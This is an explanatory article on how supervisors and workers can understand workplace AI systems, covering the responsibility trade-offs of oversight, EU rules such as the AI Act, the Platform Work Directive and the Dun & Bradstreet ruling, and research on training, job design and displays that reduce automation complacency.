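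The number of questions is also an imperfect guide to how much influence a person has. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a program could replace 20 yes-or-no questions with a single list of every possible combination of answers. The two versions are equivalent for the computer, but a person can manage 20 questions and would find a list of 1,048,576 options useless.

### Explainability and responsibility

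Chiodo and colleagues argue that this kind of involvement has an unavoidable trade-off, because more questions and answers let people see more of how a result came about but make it harder to say whose contribution caused a failure. The planner's part is clear if she only approves a finished allocation, but if she has answered 15 questions, and each answer affected the next calculation, nobody may be able to tell which answer caused the food to go to the wrong station.

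The trade-off is plausible, but their formal definitions do not prove that it is unavoidable. Better records can reduce the problem without removing it. An employer that records every answer can often rerun the program with one answer changed. If the food then goes to the right station, that answer made a difference. This test works less well when several answers cause the fault together, or when the program behaves differently each time, as language models often do.

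The clear responsibility in simple arrangements can also be misleading. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while an operator sat at the wheel to take over if needed. Chiodo and colleagues describe this arrangement as trivial monitoring. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but did not warn the operator until 0.2 seconds before, which is about as fast as a person can react. The operator had been looking down, allegedly at her phone. She, rather than Uber, bore the legal liability.

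The last person who could have acted was easy to identify, but her responsibility is less clear under the conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues. The warning came too late to give her useful knowledge or the power to prevent the crash, although she might have seen the pedestrian herself if she had been watching the road.

### Whether workers should understand a system that works well

In the arguments above, understanding matters because it helps to prevent harm. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *Freedom at Work* that workers would have a reason to understand even a system that never failed.

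She imagines a society that has become perfectly just by leaving its decisions to an algorithm nobody can understand. A trustworthy oracle has confirmed that the society is just, so its members know that it is, but not why. Many people feel that something is still wrong. Since the example rules out injustice, she concludes that the lack of understanding must itself be objectionable.

Her explanation draws on the German philosopher Hegel, who held that to be fully free, people must also be able to see their institutions as worthy of support. The argument goes roughly as follows:

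1. People cannot avoid taking some attitude to the institutions that shape their lives, such as support, indifference or opposition.
2. It is part of being free that this attitude fits what the institutions are really like, and that people hold it for reasons they can grasp.
3. To have such reasons, they need to understand what makes the institutions good or bad.
4. Work takes up much of people's lives, and AI increasingly determines how it is organised.
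5. Explanations of how a workplace uses AI are therefore valuable in themselves, as well as for safety or for challenging decisions.

She compares this with a friend who only pretends to care. Most people would rather know the truth, even if they were happier before they knew it. She adds that no job description covers every situation, so workers need to understand the point of their work to fill the gaps well.

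A critic could reply that reliable operation is enough. People happily use lifts and take medicines they do not understand, and a picker may care much more about fair pay and short walks than about the reasons for his allocations. The feeling about the imagined society may also come from a sensible habit of distrusting powerful systems that nobody can check. People may be unable to set that habit aside when they consider the example, even though it stipulates that the oracle is right.

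Vredenburgh can answer part of this. She wants explanations to be available, but she does not want to force anyone to understand their workplace, which she thinks would demand too much. Lifts and medicines also differ from workplace systems in that they do not direct what people do for eight hours a day. But she does not say how much this value should count against, for example, a more accurate system. Someone who rejects the second step also has little reason to accept the conclusion.

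The two views conflict less than they seem to, because workers rarely need details of the model to gain the understanding she has in mind. She writes that technical opacity is not the main threat. If a system has a bad purpose, people can object to it without knowing how it calculates its results, but sometimes they need to know the rules that connect inputs to outputs. When the US state of Indiana automated its welfare system, the software treated any error in an applicant's paperwork as a "failure to cooperate", which led to the loss of benefits. Anyone who knows this rule can see what is wrong with the system without reading its code.

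She is more worried about isolation and loss of control. One of her examples is Ayesha, a gig worker in Hyderabad who compares an Uber driver's selfie with his identity photo when software cannot decide whether they match. Workers on such platforms may not know what their tasks are for, and often have no colleague or manager to ask. Ayesha might learn exactly when the software fails and still not know what happens to a driver she rejects.

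This knowledge of purposes and consequences is distinct from operating knowledge, predictive understanding and mechanistic understanding. An employer can provide it even for a completely opaque model. The planner's company can tell its pickers that the system minimises total walking distance, even if that means some of them walk further than others. The pickers can then decide whether that is fair.

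### What the AI Act requires for supervisors

European Union law treats two groups of people differently. Supervisors need to know in advance where a system may fail, across all the cases they might meet. Workers subject to its decisions usually want to know why it treated them as it did and whether they can challenge the result. The main rules demand the following:

| Rule | Whom it helps | What they should get | Kind of understanding |
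|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Supervisors | A system they can monitor, interpret and stop | Operating knowledge, some predictive understanding |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Supervisors | Competence, training, authority and support | Operating knowledge |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff who use AI | General AI literacy | Basic operating knowledge |
| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Workers subject to a system | Notice of its use | None |
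| AI Act, Article 86 | People subject to a decision | The AI's role and the decision's main elements | Limited mechanistic understanding of one decision |
| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers | Main parameters and reasons for decisions | Some predictive and mechanistic understanding |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | People subject to automated decisions | Meaningful information about the logic | Some predictive and mechanistic understanding |

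Articles 14 and 26 apply to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. At work, these include systems for recruitment, promotion and dismissal, for monitoring performance, and for allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. The planner's system would probably be high-risk if it assigned orders according to each picker's past speed, but not if it used only the distance to the shelf. In the second case, the two articles would not help her with the frozen food.

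The duties for these uses do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For AI in regulated products such as machinery, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that supervisors *can* understand its relevant capacities and limitations, detect unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. These requirements apply only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues, who examined a nearly final version, read the article as requiring knowledge of the system's limits but not necessarily of all its details. They noticed that it mentions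 the system's output but not its input, which can matter just as much. The planner could interpret every allocation correctly without knowing that the shelf positions fed into the system were out of date.

Under Article 26(2), the employer must assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Laux criticised the draft Act for not specifying which qualifications supervisors need, and the final text does not specify them either. Neither article requires testing whether supervisors understand the system. But by listing competence and training separately from authority, the Act implies that the supervisory role does not by itself produce understanding.

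Article 4 covers a much wider range of AI, including ordinary office tools. Since February 2025, its original wording has required providers and employers to do what they can to ensure that staff who work with AI have sufficient AI literacy. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that governments encourage literacy instead, so employers should check the amended text for their current duty. Under both versions, literacy means being able to use AI in an informed way and being aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A general course could cover this without mentioning the warehouse system.

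### What workers can find out about decisions

Article 26 gives less to workers who are subject to a high-risk system. An employer must tell them and their representatives before using such a system, but the article does not require an explanation of how it works.

Article 86 goes further by giving people a right to an explanation of some decisions. It applies when an employer uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A picker who loses his job could learn that his manager relied on a productivity score and that late arrivals lowered it, but he could not demand a full account of how the model calculated the score from his records. Because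 the right depends on the high-risk classification, it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

Platform workers, such as couriers who get their jobs through an app, will have stronger rights under the Platform Work Directive, which EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to write into national law. Platforms will have to tell workers the main parameters their automated systems use, the relative importance of each, and how workers' data and behaviour affect decisions. Platforms will also have to give written reasons if they suspend an account or refuse payment, and a person will have to make any decision to close an account. Workers will be able to discuss a decision with a human contact and ask for a review.

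A courier who is told a system's parameters and their importance can still be unsure what rules it follows. A company could describe both of the invented priority systems as "half frozen goods, half fast delivery", although their rules differ. The Directive gives workers' representatives more detailed information and the help of an expert, which makes such gaps easier to find. The platform has to pay for the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country.

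The Directive also requires platforms to have enough people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the systems and override their decisions, and it bars platforms from dismissing or punishing them for doing so. This protection matters because a supervisor who fears for her job may leave a decision alone even when she knows it is wrong, however well the system is explained to her. But the Directive covers only digital labour platforms, so it would not protect the warehouse planner.

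### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

The EU's Court of Justice has already decided how much explanation people can demand under data protection law. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The GDPR entitled the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the parties disagreed about what that meant.

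In February 2025, the Court ruled that the company responsible for the credit check must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result.

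Such an answer is like the test order that the planner would use to find out which of the two invented priority rules her system follows. It gives the person who receives it some ability to predict how the system would handle their own case, but it may not help them predict other cases or how the next version of the model will behave.

The Court also ruled that a company cannot refuse an explanation simply by calling the information a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. This procedure can make secrecy less of an obstacle to understanding a system, but it does not reduce the difficulty caused by the system's scale.

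The ruling also applies to employers, but the right it interprets concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. As Laux notes, regulators have long warned that a decision stays in this category unless human involvement is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. If a manager always follows a computer's score when deciding whether to renew pickers' contracts, a picker would have a good argument that the decision was automated and that he is entitled to an explanation. If the manager weighs each case himself, the picker may have to rely on Article 86, which also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI.

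None of this helps a supervisor who wants to know why frozen food went to station 5, because that decision is not about her. The AI Act places duties on the provider and her employer that benefit her, but it gives her no personal right to an explanation of the system she supervises. Workers' rights may help her indirectly. If a picker asks why the system gave him the far aisles, someone at the company, quite possibly the planner, has to find out and explain it.

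## How job design and training can increase understanding

If supervisors learn little about an AI system because they spend most of their time watching it, an employer could change the job. Defenders of human oversight can reasonably argue that the research on pilots and monitors shows what happens in badly designed jobs, and that people would learn more in better ones. Supervising a system would still not be enough by itself to teach workers how it functions, but that would matter much less if changes to the job worked well and cost little.

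Schulte and colleagues collected controls for AI at work, including training, task variety and rest breaks. These controls are largely untested, and most trials of such measures come from older research on automation.

### Training on known failures

A supervisor who learns only from experience has to wait for the system to make mistakes. If one batch in a thousand contains a mistake, the planner can see about 20 mistakes a year. A vendor could collect 40 from all the warehouses that use the system and go through them with her in an afternoon. Seeing almost two years' worth of examples should improve her operating knowledge. The examples should include successes too. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, experimenters introduced participants to a mine detector by showing them sonar images of a mine it had found, one it had missed, a false alarm and a harmless scene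 it had correctly ignored.

In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested whether people need to experience failures in training or only hear about them. Twenty-four participants ran a simulated industrial process with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who had not, but they still did not check everything they should have.

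*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) taught people where an AI was reliable. A program identified groups of cases in which people should rely on the AI more or less, and described each group in plain language. In a task with pictures of roads, people and the AI were each about 79% accurate alone, and untrained people working with the AI were 77.2% accurate. The training made people working with the AI more accurate, while a simpler form of training had no significant effect. In a second task, with exam questions, the AI was about 20 percentage points better than people, and the two together scored around 75% with or without training. The researchers suspect that training helped little here because of this gap and because people already had explanations.

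Employers can also plant mistakes in routine work, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that people miss far more targets when targets are rare, and that short sessions with many targets and immediate feedback reduce misses in later periods with few. But rarity mainly made people less willing to report a target, without making them worse at telling targets from other objects. Planted mistakes may therefore keep the planner alert without improving her understanding, unless they resemble the system's real mistakes and somebody explains them afterwards.

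### Practice without the system

Allocating orders by hand mainly teaches the planner about the work, which helps her recognise a bad allocation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how much knowing the work can matter. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

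| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at ordinary cases would see little benefit from experience. Even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The study compared radiologists with different levels of experience and didn't test the effect of practice, so it doesn't show how much practice an employer should provide.

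Practice without the system should probably focus on making decisions. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their manual control was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. A planner who spends one morning a month without the system should therefore decide herself which picker gets which order, rather than hand out a list that someone else has prepared.

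She can also learn about the system during the session by predicting its allocations and then comparing her predictions with the ones it would have made. Baer and colleagues gave participants this kind of practice with line graphs, and only some learned to predict the AI well. This practice can improve predictive understanding, but not mechanistic understanding.

### Alternating between doing and supervising

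Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a much shorter break from automation in 1996. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. They detected few of its failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then did the engine task themselves for ten minutes before the automation took over again. They later detected significantly more failures than participants whose engine task had stayed automated throughout.

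This is good evidence that alternating improves monitoring, although the participants may simply have been more alert afterwards. A less reliable machine is not a substitute for alternating. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people noticed more failures when an automatic aid was less reliable, but were still worse at detecting errors than people doing the task by hand.

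Who makes the decision also affects what people learn. In three experiments published in 2022, Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina had people make choices about nutrition with simulated AI advice. People chose better with an explanation, whether or not a recommendation came with it, but they learned about nutrition only when they got the explanation alone. Making a first choice before seeing the recommendation and explanation didn't help them learn. For a few orders each hour, the planner's screen could show her the queues and the contents of the order and let her choose the station herself.

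Experts on job design recommend similar arrangements. Tegtmeier, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Criteria and Guidelines for Human-Centered Work Design*, asked 15 experts to draft criteria for digital workplaces and 68 specialists from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety to rate them online. The resulting guidelines recommend that jobs include some planning, doing and checking, as well as a change of activities, and that assistance systems leave people reasons to think and learn. The guidelines are based on expert agreement, and some reviewers wanted the institute to test them in practice.

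### Displays of uncertainty, steps and changes

Uncertainty displays are meant to give supervisors operating knowledge by showing them which outputs to check. In a 2013 driving-simulator experiment with 59 people, Tove Helldin and colleagues showed some drivers an automated car's confidence level in its ability to drive in snow. These drivers took over faster than the others when necessary, although they had spent more time looking away from the road.

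This only works if the system is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. A technology developer whom Carl Macrae interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* warned that neural networks can be "highly confident *and* wrong". A regulator added that a system may recognise a hundred abnormalities in a scan without being able to recognise a normal scan, so "nothing found" doesn't mean that the patient is healthy. The planner's system might send frozen goods to station 5 with great confidence because its training didn't cover what was unusual about the second supplier. Her employer should compare the stated confidence with the results. If the system reports 90% confidence in 1,000 allocations and 300 turn out badly, she should know that before she uses the figure to decide what to check.

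For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, a display can also show what the system did. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns the record of a finished task into a diagram of its steps and the data that passed between them. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed tasks that contained mistakes, some due to the user's instructions and some to the agent. They understood the work better and found more mistakes with the diagram than with a version that gave them only the prompt-based view. Some of these mistakes could not be found from the final result alone. People still had to do the checking themselves, and they succeeded mainly when they compared several kinds of evidence.

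The diagram shows which files an agent opened and in what order, but not why the underlying model chose those steps. That is often enough for a supervisor, who can see, for example, that an answer is wrong because the agent never opened the file with the shelf positions.

Displays could also mark recent changes. After an update, the planner's screen might flag every order that the previous version would have sent to a different station. This should help her replace outdated knowledge, but the evidence is indirect. The experiments on updates show that old habits can become harmful, but they do not show that flags correct them.

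### The co-design workshops

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had people try overseeing an AI, then asked what they would want from an oversight display. Twelve computer scientists and psychologists, aged 20 to 32 and all with experience of marking, took part in four workshops of three people each. Each workshop had two sessions of two hours. In the first, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer, and then discussed how they had worked and what they needed. In the second, each group built a paper model of its ideal interface.

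Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They later judged this inefficient, and many felt frustrated, bored or useless. Some thought it would be better to check selected answers, such as those the AI had given no points or full points, unusual ones, and those of students who had narrowly failed.

Faas and colleagues grouped the participants' wishes into four requirements:

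- **Understanding their role.** Participants wanted to know what they were responsible for. Two groups removed the button for accepting individual marks, because it tempted them to mark everything again.
- **Understanding the AI.** They asked for its accuracy, its confidence, its general marking policy and highlights of the passages that decided a mark.
- **Contributing something meaningful.** They wanted to prevent students from failing unfairly, and to add helpful comments.
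- **Contact with others.** They wanted to discuss odd answers with colleagues, and some wanted to talk to the AI as if it were one.

One participant said that overseeing the system was difficult because they had so little information about it. This suggests that a poor understanding of the AI can also leave people unsure of what their own job is. The researchers combined participants' wishes with a theory of satisfying work to produce twelve points for designers to consider. They warn that some points conflict. For example, a human-like AI may make the work more pleasant but also make people trust it too much.

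The participants were few and mostly young, and had no experience of AI marking. Their paper models can't show whether the requested features would improve understanding, and one request may even reduce it. Marking every answer is an inefficient way to supervise, but it keeps a marker's judgement sharp, so a university that removes it from the interface should schedule some marking practice elsewhere.

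### Time for review and freedom to stop

The planner could set aside an hour every Friday to review the week's stops, complaints and corrections. This would help her notice patterns she couldn't see in a single batch, for example that all the spoiled food came from one supplier. Research on debriefing, in which people discuss a recent task to learn from it, suggests that the review would be useful. A 2013 meta-analysis by Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average. These debriefs were mostly about people's own work. The planner would learn as much about an AI system only if she had records of what it did and could find out what happened to the orders afterwards.

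The employer has to keep this time free. Under Tegtmeier and colleagues' guidelines, the amount of work must fit the working hours, and time buffers are an important part of planning. If the employer cuts the Friday hour first when orders pile up, she will lose it in the weeks when there is most to review.

A worker can also learn from stopping the system, but doing so is risky for her. If she is right to stop it, she prevents the harm that would have proved her right, so her manager may see only the lost output. If he counts stops against her, she will wait until she is certain, and will rarely find out whether her weaker suspicions were right. The employer could promise not to penalise stops made in good faith and have someone examine each stopped batch, because the promise alone would make her freer to stop the system without teaching her whether she was right.

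The evidence for such promises is mostly correlational. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, Amy Edmondson found that teams whose members felt safe taking risks with one another were more likely to seek feedback and discuss errors. Teams that learn well may also come to feel safer, so the effect could run both ways. When Tegtmeier and colleagues' specialists chose their three most important criteria out of 14, "error culture" received only one vote.

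### What organisations fail to provide

Between 2019 and 2021, Macrae interviewed 35 people involved with AI in English healthcare. About half were regulators or set national standards, and only six were clinicians. He uses "supervisory degradation" to describe inadequate organisational support for the people who supervise automated systems. Interviewees said clinicians needed training and a way to override an AI's output or add information it lacked.

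Macrae's interviewees also saw a lack of people with the right expertise. One regulator's biggest concern was whether the National Health Service had the skills to specify, buy and integrate AI systems. One clinician had become a "bridge between the clinical side and the technical side", and another interviewee imagined an "AI nurse" whose job would be to supervise the systems. One manager wanted to use AI to check human readings for errors. This would leave the first judgement to clinicians, who would keep getting the practice they lose when they only monitor a system. Macrae collected concerns and ideas, but did not measure how common the gaps were or what closing them would achieve.

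For *Stakeholder-specific adoption of AI in HRM* (2025), Malin, Fleiß and Thalmann held three workshops on AI in personnel management with 12 current and future workers' representatives. The first workshop taught the participants the basics of AI, and they then had three months to study further material. They ranked control as the most important organisational requirement, followed by human oversight and clear responsibilities. They wanted people to be able to overrule the system at every step, and asked whether the IT department or the personnel department would be responsible for its mistakes.

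The representatives used "control" to mean continuous checks of the system's accuracy, for instance by giving it invented people and examining its decisions. This would build predictive understanding in the same way as the planner's test orders. They were less interested in a complete record of every step, because one of them expected that "nobody would look at it". Faas and colleagues' participants had asked to see more of the AI's reasoning after supervising without it for 20 minutes. The representatives, however, wanted assurance that somebody was checking the system, and would not necessarily do it themselves.

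### Understanding shared across a team

An employer could also divide the understanding among more people than the planner and the vendor's engineers. A technical specialist on the staff would know the model, a safety officer would look for harm to workers, and the works council, which employees elect to represent them, would hear workers' complaints. Tegtmeier and colleagues' guidelines lend this some support by recommending that "suitable specialist personnel" be able to verify an algorithm's decisions.

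Such a team has difficulty with a failure that no single member can interpret. Suppose the frozen food thaws slightly at station 5. A packer notices soft boxes but assumes the lorry was late. The planner sees orders leaving on time. The technical specialist sees that the model is as accurate as ever on last year's records, which contain only the first supplier. No worker has been harmed, so the safety officer has nothing to investigate and the works council has heard nothing. Together they could probably find the cause within minutes, but none of them has a reason to call a meeting.

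Even in a meeting, workers might overlook information that only one of them has. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy Lauterbach McLeod reviewed 65 studies of groups whose members each held different pieces of information. The groups talked much more about what everybody already knew than about what only one person knew. They were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the information.

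The team therefore needs a place to report observations that nobody can explain, and someone whose job is to compare them. Macrae's clinician who works on both sides would suit this role, because she could recognise that "soft boxes" and "no data on the second supplier" are connected. The team also needs a rule that lets someone stop the system before anyone understands the fault, since the investigation may take days. Shared understanding still depends on the packer and the planner, who are closest to the work and need to know enough to see that a soft box is worth reporting.

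### Audits and other outside assurance

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), part of the CDC, has put forward five ways to manage the risks of AI at work. Most of them place the understanding with someone other than the worker:

| Option | What it involves | Who gains the understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Reskilling | Workers, employers and safety staff learn computer science | Whoever takes the training |
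| Joint evaluation | Developers and safety staff assess the system's safety and abilities, and whether it does what its designers intended | Developers and safety staff, and the supervisor if she takes part |
| Independent audit | An outsider assesses the system's risks | The auditor |
| Certification | A certifier confirms that the system meets a set of principles | The certifier |
| Safety case | Safety staff assemble the evidence that a system is safe for a particular use | Those who assemble it |

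The CDC acknowledges that this assurance has limits. Standards for auditing AI are still immature, and an auditor may find that the vendor protects parts of the system as trade secrets. Certification will succeed only if customers or governments demand it. A design fault may also stay hidden until an employer starts using the system, and even then may be hard to trace. For example, an auditor who visited the warehouse before the second supplier's first delivery would have found nothing wrong with the frozen goods.

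Relying on someone else's assurance is often sensible. Passengers don't inspect aircraft engines, and an auditor with months of data can find that an AI system is biased against older pickers. An audit can make up for much of the supervisor's lack of mechanistic understanding, but the auditor won't be there when the food starts to thaw. Joint evaluation is more likely to improve her understanding, provided the employer sends her as well as the safety officer. She could suggest the test with a new supplier and see the result herself.

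Sadowski and Howard (2025), in *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace*, add that safety staff can use familiar methods to measure an AI system's effects even if they don't know its characteristics. The planner's employer could compare walking distances, injuries and spoiled orders before and after it introduced the system. The comparison would show whether any of these had got worse, but not why. They also distinguish measures an employer can take by redesigning the work from those only a software developer can take. Without the vendor's help, the employer could give the planner practice, review time and the right to stop the system, but it would need that help to provide a list of known failures or a display of what an update has changed.
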